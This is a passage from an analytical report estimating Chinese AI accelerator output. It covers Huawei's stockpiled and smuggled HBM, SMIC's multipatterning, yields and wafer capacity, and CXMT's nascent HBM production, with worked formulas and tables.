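At a packaging yield of 80%, that took 6.08 ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks (80% of the 13 million). At the same yield, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 2.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.28 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

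The whole calculation fits in one line. If *s* is Huawei's share of the stacks and *y* is the packaging yield, then

remaining 910Cs, in millions = (13 × *s* × *y* − 6.08) ÷ 8

Neither *s* nor *y* is known with any precision. The table shows the result for other values of *s* and *y* and keeps Epoch AI's values for everything else.

| Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks | 70% yield | 75% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
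|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| 70% | 35,000 | 95,000 | 150,000 | 265,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 215,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 265,000 | 335,000 | 410,000 | 555,000 |
| 100% | 380,000 | 460,000 | 540,000 | 700,000 |

The estimate for 2026 is sensitive to small errors because it depends on the difference between two large numbers, the stacks Huawei obtained and the stacks it had already used. If Huawei obtained 10% fewer stacks than Epoch AI assumes, it could make 37% fewer 910Cs from the remainder. Each additional 910C it made in 2025 also means one fewer in 2026. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 was 43,000 910Cs higher than Epoch AI's figure, and using it would reduce the 2026 estimate from 280,000 to under 240,000.

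Allen's industry sources said in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the remainder to 215,000. The yield has probably risen since, but the table overstates the effect of a late improvement because it applies one yield to the whole period. If Huawei lost 20% of its packages through 2025 and 10% in 2026, the remaining stacks would make 315,000 910Cs, not 410,000.

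Huawei's share of the memory might be below 80%, since the company ships only about half of China's accelerators. But the share can't be much smaller. Huawei needed 7.6 million stacks, or 58% of the total, for the chips it had already made, so a share below 58% would mean it had found a lot of memory elsewhere.

It may have done so. Epoch AI's total of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 includes 150,000 made with stockpiled memory that was left over because smuggled memory had been used instead. With or without smuggling, Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

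Much of Huawei's 2026 output therefore still uses foreign memory. Adding the 80,000 950DTs that Epoch AI assigns to smuggled HBM brings the number of units with foreign memory to 510,000, or 34% of the total. By computing power, the share is about 43%, because a 910C has a higher rated speed than a 950. Of the units that use HBM, 68% use foreign memory.

These shares could be too low. Epoch AI attributes another 240,000 units to HBM from CXMT and XMC, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. If those units turn out to have foreign memory, or slip into 2027, practically all of Huawei's HBM in 2026 is foreign. In the first case, half of the year's units depend on foreign HBM.

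### Memory that arrived after the ban

Some HBM has almost certainly kept reaching China since the end of 2024. How much is very hard to say.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that deal in Samsung's memory and that analysts allege have supplied restricted HBM to China. It counts revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. The result is enough memory for 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026, which Epoch AI says to treat as a scenario.

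That caution seems right because a distributor's revenue can rise for innocent reasons. In a year of soaring memory prices, it can earn more without selling more chips. The price used to convert revenue into memory matters just as much. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory for 150,000 910Cs comes to about $360 million, including the memory lost in failed packages. At $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Epoch AI elsewhere calls $15 very conservative. A low price is conservative for estimating what smuggling costs, but here it raises the estimated quantity of memory.

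SemiAnalysis, which first publicised the two companies' role, describes Faraday as a chip-design service rather than a distributor and says the memory was HBM2E, whereas Epoch AI assumes HBM3 or HBM3E. HBM2E fits the 910C but is too slow and too small for the 950DT. If SemiAnalysis is right, the smuggled memory would supply a smaller number of 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also thought this flow had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they allowed that there could be others.

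More recent evidence suggests that the trade continues. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, drew on interviews with smugglers, Huawei's customers and people who know its supply chain. According to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), which describes the article, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The reason given is that Chinese companies can't make enough.

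If this is accurate, it is a bad sign for domestic HBM supply in 2027, when the Ascend 960 is due. Huawei knows more than any outside analyst about what CXMT and XMC can deliver. If it expected plenty of Chinese HBM, it would have little reason to send customers to the black market, where prices have risen several-fold in a year. But Huawei may just be arranging a fallback or shifting the legal risk onto its customers, and what it tells a few of them may not apply to the whole production run.

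The article also gives no quantities. Stan quotes TechRadar, a technology news site, which criticizes the article for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information itself says the full extent of the smuggling is unclear.

Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. These denials could well be true, because they concern the companies' own sales, and memory can change hands several times after it leaves the manufacturer. TechInsights found SK Hynix memory in a Huawei accelerator released years after 2020, so some of it had reached Huawei by another path.

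Without smuggled memory, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall by 230,000 units, from 1.5 million to about 1.27 million. Shipments in the first half of the year are consistent with both totals, so they can't show whether the smuggled memory exists.

### Why a stockpile makes supply look elastic

While a stockpile lasts, output can respond strongly to price, even if the supply of new parts doesn't respond at all. Suppose a maker receives enough new memory for 200,000 accelerators a year and has a stockpile for another 600,000. It plans to spread the stockpile over two years, so it will make 500,000 units in each. Then the price rises by 20%, and it brings 100,000 units forward:

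| | Original plan | After the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Year 2 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Year 3 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

Output in the first year is 20% higher than planned, so the elasticity measured over that year alone is 1. Over all three years it is zero, because the higher price changed when the accelerators were made but not how many. A price rise can even reduce output at first, since a maker that expects prices to keep rising has a reason to hold back its stock.

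Huawei's growth in 2025 depended largely on foreign parts. Its output rose 59%, according to Patel and colleagues, when CXMT had shipped hardly any HBM. Nearly all the memory for that increase came from the stockpile, with perhaps some smuggled stacks. Anyone who extends the trend into later years is assuming that Huawei can find another 13 million stacks.

The stockpile wasn't a response to high accelerator prices in the first place, either. Chinese companies bought the memory because they expected a ban, and they could get 7 million stacks in a month because Samsung was able and willing to sell them. That was a very elastic supply, but it was Korean, and the ban has since cut off the legal part of it. (Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled foreign tools in the same way, but a tool keeps producing for years, whereas a memory stack goes into one accelerator.)

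Huawei's output without the stockpile or smuggling is a better guide to what it can sustain. Epoch AI estimates that this would be 750,000 950PRs with slower memory and 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. That is 990,000 units, or about 500,000 H100e, compared with 1.5 million units, or 880,000 H100e, when both sources are included. The estimate assumes that the 950PR's memory is Chinese, which Epoch AI considers feasible but Huawei has not confirmed. Output of 950DTs with Chinese HBM should grow as CXMT expands.

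## How many working processor dies can SMIC make?

SMIC has to replace the dies that Huawei used to get from TSMC, and it has to do this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newer way of printing circuits, because China can't buy the machines. Even so, with 20,000 wafers a month and plausible yields, SMIC could make about 3.4 million working 910C dies a year, or 12 million of the smaller dies in the 950. The real numbers could easily be half or double these, since neither company publishes its yields and estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two.

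### Printing fine lines with older machines

A chip factory builds a circuit in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects a pattern onto the film through a stencil called a mask. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. Engineers measure this by the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a single exposure can print is

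pitch = 2 × *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

where *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and *k* depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm and have an *NA* of 1.35, so their theoretical limit is 71 nm. In practice it is about 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner can print much finer lines in one exposure.

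The "7 nm" in the name of a process is a label for a generation, and no pitch on the chip is that small. But the finest lines on such a chip are still only 30 to 40 nm apart, at most half of what one DUV exposure can manage. SMIC closes the gap with multipatterning. A common form of it, self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine copies them into a temporary layer.
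2. A deposition machine covers these temporary lines with an even film.
3. An etching machine strips the film from all the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines themselves. Two thin walls of film now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 40 nm.
5. The walls serve as the stencil for etching the layer below.

For quadruple patterning, the factory uses the walls from step 4 as new temporary lines and repeats the process, which halves the pitch again. Either way, the result is unbroken parallel lines. The factory then has to cut them into separate wires, which takes more masks and exposures.

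heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes SMIC's method as exposing single layers up to four times. A factory can work that way, by printing interleaved sets of lines with separate masks. In the self-aligned version, one exposure lays out the whole grid and the films do the multiplying, so "quadruple" doesn't mean four exposures.

Each additional exposure takes scanner time, which reduces the number of wafers a factory can process. For example, a factory whose scanners can do 4 million exposures a month could process 50,000 wafers if each needs 80 exposures, but only 40,000 if a finer process needs 100. The additional deposition and etching steps take time on other machines in the same way.

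Alignment also gets harder. Suppose a factory prints two interleaved sets of wires with 20 nm gaps, and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side. The gaps then alternate between 16 and 24 nm, and wires that are too close together can short-circuit. Self-aligned patterning avoids this error because the film sets the spacing, but an uneven film produces uneven lines, and the cuts still have to land in the right place. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that placement errors get worse as multipatterning gets more aggressive.

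Finally, each additional step can introduce a particle or flaw that ruins a die. If the steps cause defects independently, their defect densities add up. Other things being equal, a process with more steps therefore has a lower yield, and the loss is greatest for large dies.

### What N+3 can do

In 2023, Huawei's phone processors used N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, uses its successor, N+3. TechInsights found that N+3 is denser than N+2 but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

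In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) give the most detailed public measurements. They cut through a Kirin 9030 and compared it with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6. The N+2 figures below and the figure for N6's second wiring layer are calculated from the percentage changes they give. The wiring layers run from lowest to highest.

| Pitch or height | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 |
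|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| First wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Second wiring layer | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Third wiring layer | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |

The important change is in the first wiring layer, where double patterning is enough at 40 nm but not at 32.5 nm. The measurements at 32.5 nm fit quadruple patterning, with wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, also fit quadruple patterning, with one exposure at 128 nm halved twice to 32 nm. The second and third wiring layers are at the limit of double patterning.

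SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. Some of that density comes from tighter layout rather than finer printing, such as putting the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6. But N6 is several generations old. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, at roughly 224 million, about twice N+3's density. Although N+3's finest pitch is smaller than the 36 nm on Intel's latest laptop processors, Intel's process is much denser overall, partly because it moves the power wiring to the back of the chip.

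The Kirin 9030 is also slow and power-hungry by current standards. Ahmad and Wagner report that its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple has better core designs as well as newer TSMC processes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of N+3 or show how an accelerator on N+3 would compare with the same accelerator on N6. But Huawei can't get its chips made on a better process, so the gap still matters for its products.

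TechInsights and SemiAnalysis seem to disagree about how much the transistors changed. According to Wccftech, TechInsights saw little improvement in the gate and fin dimensions, whereas Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis found that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5%. Together with the reduced cell height, the smaller gate pitch makes a logic cell 18% smaller on N+3 than on N+2.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, published in early 2026, reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips use N+3. Epoch AI assigns both the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, to that process. The next process, N+4, might be about a fifth denser. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, take longer to develop than N+3 and leave less margin for error. Epoch AI thinks Ascend chips will start using N+4 in late 2028, so until then SMIC's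 output of Ascend dies depends on N+2 and N+3.

### From defects to working dies

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and that a single defect ruins a die. If a die has area *A* and the wafer has *D* defects per unit of area, the average die catches *A* × *D* defects. The chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−*A* × *D*)

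This is the Poisson yield formula. Epoch AI uses it to show how much harder a large die is to make than a phone chip. It takes the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor on N+2, and supposes that 70% of the dies work. The 70% is an assumption and not a measurement. It implies

*D* = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² = 0.26 defects per cm²

At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18% (exp(−6.65 × 0.26)) for a 665 mm² die like the 910C's and 35% for a 400 mm² die like the 950's.

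The number of dies that fit on a wafer also depends on their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but some dies at the round edge are incomplete. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is 70,700 ÷ *A* − 942 ÷ √(2*A*), where *A* is the area of one die in square millimetres. The table combines the two formulas and converts the result into a year's output at 20,000 wafer starts per month (wspm). Each column assumes that all 240,000 wafers carry the same die.

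| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| Working dies per year | 3.4 million | 12 million |
| Accelerators per year | 1.7 million | 6 million |
| The same, if a fifth of packages fail | 1.3 million | 4.8 million |

These numbers are illustrative, and they leave memory out of account.

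The 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, so a wafer holds 1.8 times as many, and each is twice as likely to work. SMIC therefore gets about 3.6 times as many working dies per wafer. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies provides about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with 5 for a wafer of 910C dies. Epoch AI links the smaller dies to Huawei's move from TSMC, whose process is more mature, to SMIC.

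The comparison may overstate the number of working 950 dies per wafer, because it applies the defect density assumed for N+2 to N+3, which has more patterning steps. But N+3's defect density would have to be about 0.58 per cm², more than twice the assumed value, for a wafer to yield as few working 950 dies as 910C dies.

The designer has to join small dies in the package, which uses space and power, and each additional part can fail in assembly. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) still treats small dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

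### Clusters and spare cores

Real factories don't rely on the Poisson formula alone. Defects tend to come in clusters, and a cluster that ruins one die several times over leaves its neighbours intact. The formula is therefore too pessimistic about large dies. A common alternative is the negative binomial model,

Y = (1 + *A* × *D* ÷ α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% for the phone chip, the yield comes out at 26% for the 910C's die and 41% for the 950's. That is half as many 910C dies again as in the table.

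Designers can also rescue dies with a defect. An accelerator consists largely of identical cores, so a maker can switch off a broken one and sell the rest. Nvidia does this as a matter of course: a standard H100 has 132 of its 144 main processor blocks switched on. Suppose that interchangeable cores take up 60% of a die and that the design can spare one of them. The share of dies that Huawei could sell is then

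exp(−*A* × *D*) × (1 + 0.6 × *A* × *D*)

which comes to 36% for the 910C's die and 57% for the 950's. One spare core would double the number of usable 910C dies without any improvement at the factory. The 60% is a guess, but the effect is large for any plausible value.

This makes reported yields hard to interpret. A figure of 40% could mean that 40% of dies are perfect, or that 18% are perfect and another 22% are usable, most of them with a core switched off.

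### What yields has SMIC reached?

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in early 2025 that the yield of the 910C on N+2 had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60% (relayed by Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*). The yield had been about 20% a year earlier, according to TrendForce. The table converts each figure into working dies, assuming that it refers to single 665 mm² dies and that the Poisson formula holds.

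| Yield of a 910C die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 950 die | Working 910C dies per wafer | Working 950 dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (worked example) | 0.26 | 35% | 14 | 50 |
| 20% (early 2024) | 0.24 | 38% | 16 | 54 |
| 40% (early 2025) | 0.14 | 58% | 32 | 83 |
| 60% (Huawei's target) | 0.08 | 74% | 48 | 105 |

If the 40% figure is right, the worked example understates SMIC's output of 910C dies by more than half. But the figure may include rescued dies, or dies from TSMC, which were in every 910C that outside analysts had opened by the following summer. The same article also gave Huawei's plan for 2025 as 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, half of what IDC later counted, so its sources may have had incomplete information.

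Other evidence points to a yield closer to 20%. Tom's Hardware reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, which SMIC also makes. Patel and colleagues called SMIC's yields poor in September 2025, about seven months after the Financial Times report. They also estimated that with enough memory, China's advanced capacity could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would take 10 million dies. If this estimate covers all of SMIC's advanced capacity, which they expected to grow from 45,000 to 60,000 wspm over the year, each wafer would supply about 16 working dies, a yield of 20%. Allowing for failed packages raises the implied yield to 25%. They describe their yield assumptions as conservative.

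A yield of 20% to 40% seems reasonable for a die the size of the 910C's. There is much less evidence for the 950. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast, made before any phone using N+3 was on sale, that multipatterning would lower the process's yield. By contrast, Wccftech reported a rumour of 60% to 70% for a "5 nm" process at SMIC, along with another tipster's view that someone had made it up. Even if the rumour were true, the figure would be hard to interpret without the die size.

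### How many wafers can SMIC process?

Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wspm at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. SemiAnalysis had earlier put the 2025 figure at nearly 50,000, spread over Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Nikkei Asia's sources gave a far lower figure a few months later, saying that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes these as monthly figures and adds estimates from the bank UBS.

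| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's advanced capacity | nearly 50,000 | | |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | China's "advanced" factories | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 (target) |
| Nikkei Asia | China's output of advanced chips | | under 20,000 early in the year | 100,000 (target for 2027 or 2028) |

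The UBS figures are the least useful of these. Tom's Hardware thinks they include 22 and 28 nm chips, which are much easier to make. UBS also refers to "capacity expansion", which could mean the capacity factories add in a year rather than their total. Additions of that size would fit better with a target of 150,000 for the end of 2027.

Part of the remaining gap between 45,000 and 20,000 may be the difference between capacity and output, because a factory can have machines that it isn't using. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early and might not be able to form complete production lines with it that year because it hadn't bought the supporting equipment. If so, any estimate based on the machines SMIC has bought would be too high.

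Another way to test the estimates is to count the wafers Huawei's known products need, including its phones, whose processors are made on the same production lines as its AI processors. A wafer holds about 459 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, and at a yield of 70%, 321 work. Making 10 million phones a year therefore takes about 2,600 wspm. Epoch AI says that Huawei ships phones in the tens of millions. If 40 million a year have these processors, they need a little over 10,000 wspm.

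Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million accelerators of the 950 series. If a fifth of packages fail and each wafer yields 50 working dies, making them takes about 4,500 wafer starts per month (wspm). The 430,000 910Cs would take another 6,400 wspm if SMIC made all their dies, though some of the dies came from the TSMC stockpile. Huawei's phones and accelerators together would then need between 15,000 and 21,000 wspm.

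That is close to Nikkei Asia's figure and less than half of the estimate by Patel and colleagues. Cambricon, Alibaba and the other designers also need wafers, so the national total is probably somewhat above 20,000. But the known sales of Chinese companies don't require 45,000. If SMIC does start that many advanced wafers each month, either its yields are worse than in the worked example or many dies are in storage. Both are possible. Patel and colleagues did expect Huawei to have more dies than memory, and Cambricon's inventory has more than doubled this year.

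### Can 20,000 wafers make "millions" of dies a month?

With 20,000 wspm, SMIC could make at most 1.6 million Ascend dies a month even if every die worked, because a wafer has room for only 80 dies of the size that the 910B and 910C use. At a yield of 18% it would make 280,000, and at 40% about 640,000. Patel and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wspm to produce "millions of Ascend die per month".

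The smaller 950 die gets closer, but the article is about the 910B and 910C. At a yield of 35%, 20,000 wafers a month would supply a million 950 dies, and at 70% two million.

"Per month" is most likely a mistake for "per year". The article's forecast of SMIC's output in 2025 comes to about 2.5 million dies, or roughly 200,000 a month. As written, the sentence gives ten times that rate, which makes the supply of logic dies look practically unlimited.

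Two of its related claims hold up better. The first is that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million dies. Nine per cent of 45,000 wspm is about 49,000 wafers a year, which would give 680,000 working 910C dies at a yield of 18% and 1.6 million at 40%. The claim is therefore true only if the yield is at least 26%. The second is that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. With 45,000 wspm, it would make 7.6 million 910C dies at a yield of 18% and 17 million at 40%, but 27 million Ascend 950 dies even at 35%.

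### Who gets the wafers?

SMIC will not make only AI processor dies. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide how much of it each chip designer gets. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

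Huawei also has to choose between its own products. A wafer can supply processors for 321 phones or dies for 7 of the 910C. With the 950 it can supply dies for 25 accelerators, so moving a wafer from phones to AI costs Huawei far fewer phones per accelerator than it used to:

| | Phones given up per accelerator |
|---|---|
| 910C | 46 |
| 950 | 13 |

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phone chips without leaving China short of phones, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their chips made at TSMC. Cutting back would be a sacrifice for Huawei, but it could be done much faster than building a factory. If Huawei gave up a quarter of the 40 million phones in the example, it would free 2,600 wspm, enough to make dies for about 780,000 more 950s a year, before packaging losses.

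The choice matters more if the lower capacity estimate is right. If SMIC has 60,000 wspm in 2026, an Ascend allocation of 20,000 is a third of the total and leaves plenty for phones. If China has only 20,000, phones take half, and Huawei's accelerators share the rest with chips from every other designer. An Ascend allocation of 5,000 would still be enough for 3 million Ascend 950 dies a year, or 1.2 million finished accelerators.

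Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is just starting up as a second source of wafers. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which cites Reuters, gives a forecast of several thousand wafers a month there by the end of 2026. For example, 3,000 wafers a month would produce 1.8 million 950 dies a year at SMIC's supposed yield, though a new line will almost certainly have a lower yield at first.

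Raising yields may be a quicker way to get more dies than adding capacity. The expansion from 60,000 to 80,000 wspm that Patel and colleagues expect for 2027 would increase capacity by a third. If SMIC raised the yield of the 950's die from 35% to 58%, the level that the Financial Times figure implies, it would get about two-thirds more working dies from its existing machines.

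## How much high-bandwidth memory can China make?

Chinese companies still make very little HBM. CXMT's expected capacity would supply enough for roughly 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026, but news reports from October and November suggest that the real number will be well below that. If CXMT expands as analysts expect, output could grow about sevenfold between 2026 and 2028, or more if yields improve.

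### From wafer to stack

HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer, much like laptop memory. To make the dies stackable, the factory adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that carry signals and power from one die to the next. An etching machine cuts holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*), and other machines line the holes and fill them with metal. The vias take up room that could have held memory. Ordinary DRAM from SK Hynix, the market leader, holds 85% more data per square millimetre than the company's HBM3 (Patel, Xie and Bennett 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

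Next, the factory adds tiny solder bumps to both faces of most dies. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down the back until the vias are exposed, leaving silicon about 50 micrometres thick. After testing and cutting the wafer, it stacks eight or twelve working dies on a base die, which routes data between the stack and the processor.

Memory makers bond the dies in two ways. Samsung and the American company Micron press and heat each die in turn, with a film between the dies. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Its method is faster and removes heat better, but is worse at keeping thin dies flat. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, while *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) treats this as unsettled. The compound could also slow CXMT down, because SK Hynix developed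 its version over years with a Japanese supplier that sells it to nobody else, so CXMT has to develop one with another supplier.

### How losses compound

A single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer succeeds with probability *p* and the stack has *n* layers of DRAM, then

stack yield = *p*ⁿ

| Success rate per layer | Eight-high stack | Twelve-high stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
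| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Real stacks do somewhat worse than this as they get taller. Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that a slight tilt can be harmless after a few layers but build up and cause a failure higher in the stack.

The formula covers only stacking. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of its eight-high stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of 24.5%. Multiplying these rates is valid only because the factory tests dies before stacking them. If it stacked untested dies, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight working dies (0.35⁸). Tests also miss some faults. If 2% of the dies that pass are bad, 15% of stacks fail for that reason alone.

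A 70% yield for eight layers means each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, 59% of twelve-high stacks would survive, and the overall yield would drop to about 20%. The 144-gigabyte version of Huawei's 950DT probably needs twelve-high stacks. Epoch AI chose the 96-gigabyte version for its estimate partly because eight-high stacks are closer to what CXMT can make.

CXMT loses 65% of its dies before stacking and only 30% of its stacks afterwards, according to Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking the main obstacle to its HBM. Patel, Xie and Bennett think the dies are the harder part for the whole industry. One reason is that power has to travel through the vias to the top of the stack, and DRAM draws a lot of it when it refreshes its contents. SK Hynix put almost six times as many vias in its HBM3E and cut the voltage loss by up to 75%. CXMT has to learn this kind of layout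 for itself.

### The producers

CXMT is the only Chinese company with both large DRAM factories and an HBM product that customers are testing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's capacity was 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 350,000 by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. Only a small part of that capacity is for HBM.

XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJ Semiconductor packages them. Patel, Xie and Bennett described this operation as research-scale in August 2025. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

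There is little evidence that other producers can supply much HBM. YMTC was preparing to make DRAM in October 2025 and exploring an HBM partnership with CXMT, according to a DIGITIMES report relayed by Tom's Hardware. It already joins layers of silicon in its flash chips, which is useful experience for stacking, but it is still some way from an HBM product. Epoch AI expects Swaysure and JHICC, two smaller DRAM makers, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. However, Citrini Research reports that the government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Swaysure, JHICC and XMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. If these companies need CXMT's technology to make competitive DRAM, they are unlikely to produce much HBM soon.

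The packaging company JCET has also shown an HBM3E design, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, but JCET can't manufacture the memory.

### Is CXMT shipping HBM in volume?

HBM generations run from HBM2 through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. During the year, the reports shifted to HBM3E, and they differ on how far CXMT has got.

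The Information published *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* at the end of August. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), based on accounts from two people familiar with the matter, followed in October. A week later, the Korean journalist 고 (2026) compared CXMT with its Korean rivals in *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차*. The table lists these reports alongside other accounts from the same year.

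| 2026 | Source | Status of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tom's Hardware, citing Chosun Biz | HBM3 mass production planned for this year; samples already with Chinese developers |
| June | Wccftech | HBM3 was due in the first half of the year, but no orders for mass production yet |
| June | Wang and colleagues | Still struggling to stabilise supply of eight-high HBM3 |
| August | The Information | HBM3E in production in small quantities |
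| September | Epoch AI | With XMC, enough HBM for 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026 |
| October | Reuters | HBM3E samples with several designers; limited production within two months; yield of 20–30% |
| November | 고 | HBM3E yield low and costs high; limited production for Chinese AI chip companies |
| November | Downing | No Chinese company makes HBM in volume |

The August and October reports are compatible, because CXMT could have made wafers for samples in August and still be preparing to sell HBM3E in December. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes the summer's output as risk production, meaning early manufacturing before a product is fully proven, and suggests that mass production could come in 2027.

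Epoch AI's estimate is much harder to reconcile with the rest. Epoch assumes a five-month lag between starting the memory wafers and finishing the accelerator, so the wafers for 2026 accelerators had to be started by the end of July. HBM3E that CXMT starts making in November or December can't be in a finished accelerator before about April 2027. The 240,000 units would therefore need HBM3, or HBM3E from the trial runs, but CXMT apparently still wasn't ready to mass-produce HBM3 in June. Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3.

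CXMT is unlikely to have sold much HBM before 2026. It could be supplying Huawei discreetly, since Huawei doesn't name its memory suppliers, but CXMT is now a listed company, and its filings show that ordinary DRAM accounted for about 99% of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion. If the remaining 1% all came from HBM at $15 per gigabyte, CXMT sold about 6 million gigabytes, enough for 45,000 910Cs before packaging losses.

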